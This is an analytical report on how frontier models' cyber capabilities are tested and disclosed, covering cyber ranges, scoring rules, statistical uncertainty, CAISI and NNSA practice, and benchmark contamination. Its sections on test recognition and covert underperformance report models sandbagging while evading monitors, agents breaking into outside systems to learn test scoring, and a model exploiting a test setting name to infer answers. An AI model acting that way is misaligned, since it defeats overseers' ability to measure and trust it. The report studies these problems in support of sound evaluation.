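A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which a model must carry out a complete attack. The AI Security Institute's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network, and the attack takes 32 steps, from first scouting to full control. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview got ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It finished three of them, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average.

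The model could not finish the other range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the section made up of ordinary office computers. In May the institute tested a newer version of the same model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that this version finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten.

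Such tests soon become too easy as models improve. In November 2025, the institute estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Both of the institute's ranges had been completed within about a month of its first report on Mythos Preview, so a government that based its threshold on them in the spring would have needed new ranges by the summer.

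CyScenarioBench, also from Irregular, has ten long scenarios in which a model must plan an attack and recover from its mistakes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59 percent of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 27 percent. Epoch AI lists 36.7 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and confirmed with Irregular that results from different developers are comparable.

### How the scoring rule decides a designation

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and a threshold of 50 percent, and the model from the earlier example solves each task one time in ten. If the tester averages all attempts, the model scores about 10 percent and isn't covered. If one success in ten attempts is enough to count a task as solved, the expected score is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent, and the model is covered. With six attempts it would score about 47 percent and with seven about 52 percent, so one extra attempt per task could change the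 designation.

That calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the model finds every task equally hard, which is rarely true. One example is SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 percent of the tasks on the first attempt. Under those assumptions, four attempts would have raised the score to about 96 percent, but the actual figure was 68.7 percent because the model kept failing many of the same tasks. Officials therefore have to run the extra attempts to get an at-least-once score, because they can't calculate it from the average score.

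Several published results would come out very differently under another rule.

| Model and test | Stricter rule | More generous rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (first version), "The Last Ones" | 30% of attempts finished | 69% of steps completed, on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, CyScenarioBench | 27% of attempts succeeded | 60% of scenarios solved at least once |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SRE-Bench | 56% solved on the first attempt | 69% solved within four attempts |
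| Mythos Preview, ExploitGym | 17% solved through the intended flaw | 25% solved through any flaw |

On the first two tests, a 50 percent threshold would cover the model under the generous rule and miss it under the strict one.

Publishers also differ in how many attempts they allow and how they score them. According to Epoch AI, the AI Security Institute reports average success on a single attempt, while OpenAI has counted one of its own ranges as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeded. Anthropic allows eight attempts in its test of smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency) and adds up the simulated money the model steals.

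An at-least-once rule makes sense when attackers can retry freely, but on a closely watched network the first failure may alert the defenders. Cheng and colleagues note that attackers may get only one chance to use an exploit, which makes reliable exploits valuable. For such networks the average is a better measure, because an at-least-once rule would exaggerate the danger.

### How much of a score is luck

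Ten attempts are few. When a model succeeds in three of ten, its true success rate could be well above or below 30 percent. Statisticians describe the uncertainty with a confidence interval, and a common choice for small samples is the Wilson interval. For an observed rate *p* in *n* attempts, its ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. Three successes in ten give an interval from about 11 to 60 percent. Six in ten, the newer version's result on the same range, give about 31 to 83 percent. The intervals overlap a good deal, and two equally capable versions would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The better evidence that the newer version really had improved is that it also finished "Cooling Tower", where every other model had failed ten times out of ten. Even a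 score of zero in ten leaves room for a true rate as high as 28 percent.

This kind of luck can produce wrong designations. If the threshold is 50 percent over ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 30 percent has about a 15 percent chance of succeeding at least five times and being covered by mistake. A model with a true rate of 60 percent has about a 17 percent chance of falling short of the threshold.

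More attempts would reduce the margin of error, and the government can afford them. At a 30 percent success rate, cutting the margin to about five points either way takes roughly 320 attempts. At 100 million tokens each, that is 32 billion tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens, so the test would cost around a quarter of a million dollars, or more if the model writes a lot, since output costs five times as much. That is cheap for a national security decision, though 320 long attempts might be hard to fit into a few weeks.

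More attempts reduce the uncertainty about the model's success rate on this cyber range, but not about how it would do on a different network. Officials also need a rule for close cases. If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts and the threshold is 50 percent, two officials applying that threshold could reach different decisions. A cautious official could cover the model because its true rate might be above 50 percent, while a lenient one could leave it uncovered because its true rate probably isn't.

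### What a government could add

The US government has material for a test that companies and universities mostly lack. Whether the agencies used any of it is unknown.

The most obvious material for a classified benchmark is the software flaws that US intelligence agencies keep secret so that they can exploit them. A model can't have read about those in training, which would solve the problem that OpenAI had with ExploitBench. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench does something similar on a small scale. It has 22 challenges, 21 of them built on flaws that were new when OpenAI published the results. GPT-6 Astra solved ten and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. A government collection could be larger and could cover military or industrial equipment.

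If a test uses a secret flaw and a closed model runs on its developer's servers, the developer could learn of the flaw from its logs, so the test would have to run in an environment that the government controls. If the model finds the flaw, the NSA learns that other people with similar models could soon find it too. That is useful to know, but it gives the agency an interest in the result that has little to do with whether the model should go to trusted partners.

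The government could also build replicas of sensitive networks, such as a military command system or the control room of a power company. The AI Security Institute's ranges are generic by design, and a model that can take over an invented company's network may fail on one with unusual equipment. A faithful replica would test whether a model could take over a particular sensitive network. It would also reveal the real network's weaknesses, which is a good reason to classify it.

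Intelligence on real attackers could help testers set the token budget and the number of attempts. The institute stopped its runs at 100 million tokens, when Mythos Preview was still improving. A criminal gang might stop sooner, while a foreign intelligence service might spend a hundred times as much on an important target. If the NSA knows what such groups spend, how long they wait and which tools they already have, it can choose limits that match them. Without that knowledge, the budget depends mostly on what the tester can afford.

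Finally, the NSA could give the same tasks to its own operators. Published cyber results rarely include a proper human comparison; the institute's 20 hours for "The Last Ones," for example, is an estimate. OpenAI has done better in biology, where it gave one of its tests to 12 experts with doctorates and used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4 percent, as a guide for its threshold. The NSA could test junior and senior operators and set the threshold where a model matches one group or the other, which would tie the score to a level of human skill. It could also measure how much faster operators work with the model than without it, since most attackers will probably use a model as an assistant.

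### Problems that classification does not remove

#### Weak elicitation

Secrecy keeps tasks out of a model's training data, but it doesn't help testers bring out a model's full abilities. OpenAI's and Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra may show how much the effort put into testing matters. OpenAI's specialists gave the model the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system, high reasoning effort and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised it for safety but weren't allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours the model had broken into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

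Irregular saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its protections in place. Irregular and OpenAI may define "hardened" differently, or Irregular may have picked tougher targets or given the model less time or fewer helpers. The difference matters because OpenAI's highest risk category, "Critical", depends on attacks against hardened systems. OpenAI put Astra in that category, but a tester who had only Irregular's results might not have. Government testers working with an unfamiliar model for a few weeks could easily underestimate it in the same way.

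#### Refusals and versions

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and Fable's are designed to block some dangerous cyber work. If the NSA tested Fable, refusals would count as failures, and the score would partly measure Anthropic's filters. The effect can be large. GPT-6 Astra's score on an OpenAI test about fixing errors in biology experiments rose from 48 to 63 percent after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. Testing without safeguards avoids the problem, but then the government has to decide whether the designation also applies to the guarded product that most customers use, which the order doesn't specify.

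Developers also keep changing models while others test them. Epoch AI distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview, about as capable as GPT-5.5 on cyber tasks, from the much stronger one that Anthropic's partners received on April 7, and credits the stronger version with finishing "Cooling Tower". If that is right, the institute's first report described a weaker model than the one already in use. The same could happen under the order, because developers submit models still in development. An early version could fall below the threshold even if the released version exceeds it.

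#### Models that recognize a test

A classified task can still look like a test because the company on the simulated network has no real customers, nobody answers its email, and the goal is to retrieve a meaningless string. A model that detects these signs may behave differently from one that treats the situation as real.

Anthropic examines a model's internal activity for signs that it has recognized a test and let this affect a choice. It found such signs in 43 percent of transcripts from its audits of Mythos 5.2's general behavior, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post that reports these figures, objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the recognition changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. The audits weren't cyber tests, where the rate could be higher or lower. A model might hold back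 in a test, or it might try harder, as when OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems in July, apparently to learn how their test was scored.

#### Covert underperformance

A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag tests without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI had told it to, so this is evidence that the model can sandbag, not that it does so unprompted. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1. But it also rates that model among its most capable at completing hidden side tasks undetected, which makes the clean monitoring record less reassuring. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that covert abilities may be stronger than the company believes.

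This problem is especially awkward for a test with a threshold, because a low score lets a model through. One check is to train a copy of the model briefly on similar tasks and see whether its score rises by more than the practice should explain. That requires deeper access to the model than sending it questions, and the order doesn't guarantee such access.

#### Mistakes in the test

Benchmarks often contain errors, and outsiders find many of them. OpenAI found that the public grading software for SEC-bench Pro didn't reliably detect whether a model had found the right flaw, so it improved the software and told the maintainer. Epoch AI found that about 5 percent of the tasks in CyberGym, another public benchmark, had descriptions too vague to solve fairly. In one of OpenAI's private biology tests, some early versions of a model used the name of a setting in the test software to work out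 how many answers were correct. OpenAI's staff caught this by reading the transcripts. Cleared staff would have to find all such mistakes in a classified benchmark themselves.

#### Networks without defenders

The AI Security Institute's ranges had no security staff or defensive software, and the tests didn't penalize a model for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The institute plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

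Including defenders in a test may matter more as other scores rise. In Irregular's shorter challenges, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws. In evasion it scored 52 percent, against 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A benchmark without defenders would show a large improvement between the two models but leave out the one skill that barely improved. The NSA could put its own defenders on a replica network, but each attempt would take up skilled people's time, and the result would depend partly on who was on duty. Running 320 attempts that way would be impractical, and with fewer attempts the most realistic test would also have the widest margin of error.

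## CAISI and the nuclear weapons agency: what government testers disclose

US agencies were testing frontier models well before Trump signed Executive Order 14409. CAISI tested them for dangerous skills such as hacking and published some of the results. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, tested Anthropic's models for nuclear knowledge and kept its findings secret. The two agencies' past practices give some idea of what the officials in charge of the cyber benchmark might disclose.

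### The agreements with developers

CAISI can't compel a company to hand over a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in 2024, when the unit was still called the AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

The agreements let CAISI test a model before and after its public release. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Staff from other agencies can join the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of government specialists that CAISI convenes. The agreements also provide for testing in classified environments.

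A month before the order, the government already had early access to unreleased models and a way to use classified information in tests. The order added a threshold, a designation and the trusted partners, and reduced NIST to an advisory role. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report.

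### Forty evaluations, a handful of reports

NIST wrote in the May announcement that CAISI had "completed" more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased. Some have since misreported this as the number of evaluations published. For example, The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) says the agency published more than 40.

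The number of published reports is far smaller. NIST's news pages show three CAISI reports on particular models by that date, all on models from Chinese developers: several DeepSeek models in September 2025, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. In late 2024, under its old name, the unit also published two joint tests with its British counterpart, one of an Anthropic model and one of an OpenAI model. The news pages may be incomplete, but they are unlikely to be missing 35 reports.

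CAISI's five published reports may not all belong in NIST's count of 40 evaluations. NIST was counting evaluations under its agreements with developers, and CAISI needs no agreement to test a Chinese model that anyone can download. CAISI had published about one in eight of the evaluations if its reports on Chinese models belong in the count, and about one in twenty if they don't.

CAISI was also slow to publish results even before it was told to stop publishing them. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that the unit tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders couldn't decide what to do with them.

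### The GLM-5.2 report

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most detailed recent example of what it publishes. The 21-page report covers an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on June 16. CAISI compared the model with three American models and with DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks of cyber skill, software engineering, science and mathematics. Eight are public. CAISI built the ninth, PortBench, and keeps its tasks private.

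| Benchmark (percent) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: steps completed toward working attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: 285 hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software bugs | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |

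CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. It rated the model's cyber skills on par with those of Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and its overall skills on par with those of GPT-5.2 (December 2025).

Z.ai described its model's coding as between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai can't have trained on PortBench's tasks, so the private test is a useful check on the company's claim. It isn't conclusive, because translating programs is a different skill from fixing bugs.

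In CAISI's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI added a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals). But it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to write exploits without stating a malicious purpose. The model seems to react more to how a request is worded than to what the request would help someone do. In any case, people who download an open-weight model can remove its refusals.

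The report also discloses most of the test conditions needed to interpret a score. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, in the compressed version that Z.ai appears to offer customers, and first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to rule out a faulty setup. It tested the American models with their outer safeguards, such as filters, switched off. The models ran in a standard agent from Inspect, a public testing toolkit.

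For the puzzles, each model had a budget of one million "weighted" tokens. Output counted in full, new input at 23 percent, and all input, including text the model reread, at 2 percent. An agent that used nearly all its budget on rereading could process almost 50 million tokens. Comparing the one million directly with the 50 million that Britain's AI Security Institute allowed on its puzzles would therefore be very misleading.

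### How item response theory puts models on one scale

CAISI bases its statement that GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 on item response theory, a method from human exams. If two students take different exams that share some questions, an examiner can use the shared questions to work out which exam was harder and then compare the students fairly. CAISI does the same with models tested on different sets of benchmarks.

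Each model has an ability, *θ*, and each task a difficulty, *δ*. The probability that the model solves the task is

*p* = σ(*θ* − *δ*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*))

When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. Only the differences between abilities and difficulties matter, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of successes and failures. CAISI used 35 models and 15 benchmarks for its overall chart.

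CAISI then rescales the scores so that each 400-point increase in a model's score multiplies its odds of success by ten, as in chess ratings. If a model solves a task half the time, or at odds of one to one, a model 400 points stronger has odds of ten to one and solves it 91 percent of the time. On a task 400 points harder, the weaker model succeeds 9 percent of the time and the stronger one 50 percent.

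The published scores allow a rough check. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3 percent of the hacking puzzles, so its odds of solving one were 0.65. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5 percent, so its odds were 2.39, or 3.7 times as high. If all the puzzles were equally hard, that ratio would mean a gap of 400 × log₁₀ 3.7, or about 227 points. The same calculation for ExploitBench gives only about 161 points.

The two benchmarks disagree more sharply about the best American models. GPT-5.5 scores about 39 points higher than Mythos Preview on the puzzles and about 116 points lower on exploits. Only the first gap could be due to chance. CAISI's formula gives each model a single ability score, so it can't represent a model that is better at one kind of hacking than another. The final score depends on how many tasks of each kind are included. CAISI chose the formula because it is simple and predicts results well, which is reasonable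 for a trend chart. Using it for a threshold would be riskier, because whoever picked the mix of tasks would partly decide which models passed.

### What an outsider can check

Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and rerun the public benchmarks with the agent and budgets that CAISI describes. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench or the private safeguard tests, and testers need the developers' permission to use the American models with their filters off. The report gives totals for each benchmark but not task-by-task results, so readers can't refit the ability scale.

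The report also doesn't state how many attempts each model had. GLM-5.2 may have had one per puzzle, because CAISI gives its puzzle score a standard error of 2.9 points, which matches the usual formula for 285 puzzles with one attempt each.

ExploitBench has 41 flaws with 16 steps each. The standard errors for all four models in the table match what CAISI would get if it gave each model three attempts at each flaw and counted every step as an independent result, for a total of 1,968 results (41 × 16 × 3). But the steps aren't independent, since a model that fails early on a flaw usually misses the later steps too. If CAISI did calculate the errors this way, the real uncertainty is larger than the 0.9 points it reports for GLM-5.2.

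*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), released six days after the GLM-5.2 report, supports that suspicion. It gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24 percent on ExploitBench instead of 21.4 percent. The gap is nearly three times the reported standard error, so either the setup changed or the reported error was too small.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found GLM-5.2 about as good as Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, but the model only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on AISI's simulated networks. CAISI's report included no such networks, so it may overstate how close GLM-5.2 would come to the American models in a long attack.

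### The June instruction to stop publishing

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The Journal linked the decision to growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

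Concern about misuse justifies careful testing but doesn't explain why a report on the tests would be dangerous. A simpler explanation is that officials wanted to decide who speaks for the government before CAISI published anything that might conflict with the NSA's classified results. The sources don't confirm this, though it fits a pause tied to carrying out the order.

Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, wrote on June 26 to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help later researchers and the companies and nonprofits that build tests. He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI, so he was not opposing the order. His examples of useful publication were all about Chinese models: CAISI's findings on how far they trailed American ones, and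 its warnings to businesses about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's.

In July Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cited two people familiar with CAISI's work who confirmed that it had continued testing. The article also notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI's findings may have stayed private, or it may have found less. The British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

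### What CAISI has published since

The pause on Chinese models lasted less than six weeks. CAISI finished the GLM-5.2 assessment on July 8 and released it on July 17, according to NIST (2026). The joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed on July 23, a week after the model came out and before the planned release of its weights. According to Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), CAISI assessed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, in September and found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

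Chinese models are therefore an exception in practice, but they were already the only models to which CAISI had devoted a report since taking that name in June 2025. Those earlier reports were unfavorable. NIST (2025) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged the leading American models by about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The June instruction may have stopped planned reports on American models, but CAISI had not been publishing such reports regularly.

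American models still appear as comparisons. The GLM-5.2 report names three and gives their scores with filters off, even for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had never released to the general public. The text of the Kimi K3 assessment does not name the American models. UK AISI and CAISI wrote that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 never got as far as running its own code in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average.

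The unit is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its other recent publications are mostly about methods, including a draft guide to measuring how much a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. In October its partner Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and reported that they were generally right about half the time, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). So a company can still publish findings from work with the unit, at least when they cover the whole industry.

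The unit's official role, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to lead "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks. That wording does not require the unit to publish its evaluations, so it can withhold results even when they are unclassified.

### The nuclear weapons agency and Anthropic

The NNSA began working with Anthropic in April 2024. Anthropic placed a version of Claude in a Top Secret computing environment, where government specialists could question it about nuclear weapons without exposing secrets to the company's ordinary systems. They looked for answers that might help someone build a weapon, and later tested newer versions. Neither side has published the questions, the scoring or the conclusions about what weapons information Claude could provide.

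The partners were more open about a safeguard that came out of the tests, a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. It should allow a student's question about how a reactor works but flag a request for weapon design details. Anthropic built it using a list of warning signs that the NNSA supplied. An Anthropic official told Wired in October 2025 that the list is controlled but not classified, so engineers without clearances, including those at other companies, can work with it.

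Anthropic published the results in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025) and an accompanying technical account. The test set was several hundred synthetic prompts, written for the test rather than taken from real users' conversations. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of about 96 percent.

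Those figures fit together only if roughly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. Harmful prompts are much rarer in real conversations, so false alarms can outnumber correct detections even when the false-alarm rate is low. If the set had 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless, and zero false alarms in 80 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 4.6 percent. Suppose the true rate were 1 percent and one nuclear conversation in a thousand were harmful. Out of 100,000 nuclear conversations, the classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful ones but also flag about 1,000 innocent ones. After launch, Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about Middle East news, and it added a further review step to identify these errors.

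The detection figures also don't measure how dangerous Claude would be without the filter. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected in Wired that a model with no sensitive nuclear material in its training data would do poorly in such tests however good the questions were. The results might answer her objection, but they are secret, so outsiders can't use them to judge it.

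### Secrecy by statute and secrecy by order

The NNSA had less choice about secrecy than the designers of the cyber benchmark. Congress created a category of secrets called Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and redefined it in the 1954 Act. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special materials they need, and the use of those materials to produce energy. Unless the government has declassified it or removed it from the category, information in these areas is secret from the moment it exists, without an official having to decide that a leak would do damage.

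The cyber benchmark depends on such a decision, made under the Obama administration's executive order on classification. A president acting alone can rewrite that order, but only Congress can change the definition of Restricted Data. The executive branch must follow the 1954 Act's procedure to release any of that data, and the usual dates for automatic declassification don't apply to it.

The government has long argued that the Atomic Energy Act also covers nuclear weapons information that private people work out for themselves, though the courts have never fully settled the point. On that view, a model that produced a workable weapon design would be creating Restricted Data as it wrote, which is a strong reason to run the test inside a secure facility. No equivalent law makes a hacking technique secret as soon as a model discovers it.

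The nuclear case is therefore a poor precedent for keeping a cyber threshold secret, but it shows that an agency bound by very strict secrecy can put some of its knowledge into a form that uncleared engineers can use.

### Hidden methods and a shared baseline

One argument against publishing assessments is that foreign developers could learn which tasks the government uses and train their models on them. Attackers could also learn which model is most worth stealing, since scores with the filters off measure what a stolen model could do. Companies might hesitate to hand over unreleased models if a bad result could become public before launch.

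CAISI's own practice weakens the argument that silence protects its testing methods. The GLM-5.2 report explains what PortBench measures without revealing any tasks, and describes the 30 malicious requests without printing them. Each time CAISI assesses a Chinese model, it also describes its methods to the developers with the most reason to study them. If these disclosures are safe, protecting methods can't be the main reason for CAISI's silence about American models.

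Protecting results is a better reason for secrecy. Anyone can test a model they can download, but perhaps only the developer and the government know what an unreleased closed model can do. That justifies withholding results until the model is released. Withholding them afterwards is harder to justify when the British institute publishes cyber results for the same American models, leaving US readers to rely on a foreign government for them.

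When the government doesn't publish scores, other testers also lose a shared baseline. A company or university testing a new model can first run GPT-5.5, or Mythos Preview if it has access, on ExploitBench and compare the result with CAISI's score. If the scores aren't close, something in its setup is probably wrong. CAISI used Z.ai's published scores in the same way. Without government figures, testers must rely on those from developers, who choose their own tools, budgets and scoring rules. The Federation of American Scientists objects to accepting such consequential judgments on "institutional faith" when officials could offer evidence that others can verify.

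Secrecy also hurts the government, because fewer people can catch its mistakes. Outsiders can notice that CAISI's margins of error on ExploitBench look too narrow only because CAISI published them. The same mistake in the NSA's benchmark could make a model seem safely below the threshold when the result was too close to call, and only people with clearances could catch it.

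## Private test sets in open research: what secrecy protects

AI researchers outside government also keep test items secret, for reasons unrelated to national security. Their experience helps distinguish secrecy that keeps a test valid from secrecy that serves another purpose.

### How a public benchmark loses its value

A public benchmark can lose its value in two ways. The first is contamination, which happens when test items end up in a model's training data and the model partly remembers the answers. The second is overfitting, which happens when developers tune to the benchmark. If a company repeatedly keeps whichever version of its model scores best, it selects for the quirks of those particular items as well as for real skill, even if it has carefully removed the test items from its training data.

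Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured how much contamination had inflated scores on GSM8k, then the standard test of school arithmetic. They had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style and kept this new set, GSM1k, private. To check that the two sets were alike, they asked people to pick out the one new problem among five. People were right 22 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. Under a time limit, people also solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones.

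Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8k. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k problems tended to drop further, which suggests memorization, although the relationship was loose. The leading models of the time barely dropped. Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong models learn to solve such problems even if they have seen the answers. Mistral's smaller models dropped while its largest did not, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for only the largest.

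A model's memory of a test matters more on tasks that skill alone can't solve. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs from public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The company had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. For some tasks, all three could recite the original programmer's fix or details of the description. In one case, the Google model did so from the task's reference number alone.

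Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an older OpenAI model often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions for not using a particular name that the task description never gave. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass such a test, but a skilled programmer who has never seen it will probably fail.

About 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16 percent, are faulty. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84 percent. In July CAISI reported a score of 89.6 percent for Mythos Preview, so if CAISI ran all 500 tasks, the model passed at least about 30 of the faulty ones. It may have guessed well or memorized the fixes, and nobody can tell which from the score.

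OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. Keeping the tasks private would not have fixed them. OpenAI isn't a neutral judge of these benchmarks because it competes on them, but others can check its findings because the tasks are public.

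### FrontierMath: who has seen the problems

FrontierMath was an attempt to avoid contamination by writing new problems and keeping most of them private. Mathematicians wrote hundreds of problems for Epoch AI, and a typical one would take a specialist several hours to solve. The current version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, has 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4, the hardest. Only 12 are public. But Epoch AI publishes the prompt, the code, the limit of one million tokens per problem and the scoring rule, which gives one point for a correct answer and none otherwise. It also posts logs of models working on the public problems.

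Epoch AI hid the FrontierMath problems from the public but not from OpenAI. It explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the statements and most of the solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, so other developers were competing against a rival that had most of the answers. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

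Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI, because its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It got that permission shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model, and disclosed the terms of ownership and access only later. Many of the mathematicians hadn't known that an AI company was involved, though the contract would have allowed Epoch AI to tell them so. OpenAI was therefore only partly responsible for the late disclosure. In a reply to the online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI called its handling of the disclosure a mistake and added that OpenAI's agreement not to train on the problems was only verbal.

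OpenAI may have kept the agreement, but outsiders had no good way to check. Epoch AI's remedy was a hold-out set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the statements but not the solutions. If an OpenAI model did much worse on those than on the other problems, that would be reason to suspect it had been trained on the other problems' solutions.

The hold-out set is a useful check but a weak one. When a model solves about half the problems, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 10 points between a set of 50 problems and the other 250. Only a gap of about 15 points would be clear evidence of something other than chance. A drop of 8 points, the largest found on GSM1k, could go unnoticed here. OpenAI would also have the problem statements, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them, or train a model on similar problems.

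FrontierMath's hidden problems contained many mistakes. The earlier version had 350 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, and in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of them (42 percent). SWE-bench Pro wasn't much better, so publishing the tasks doesn't guarantee quality. But because its tasks were public, a company that hadn't written SWE-bench Pro could audit it, while few people outside Epoch AI and OpenAI could have audited FrontierMath.

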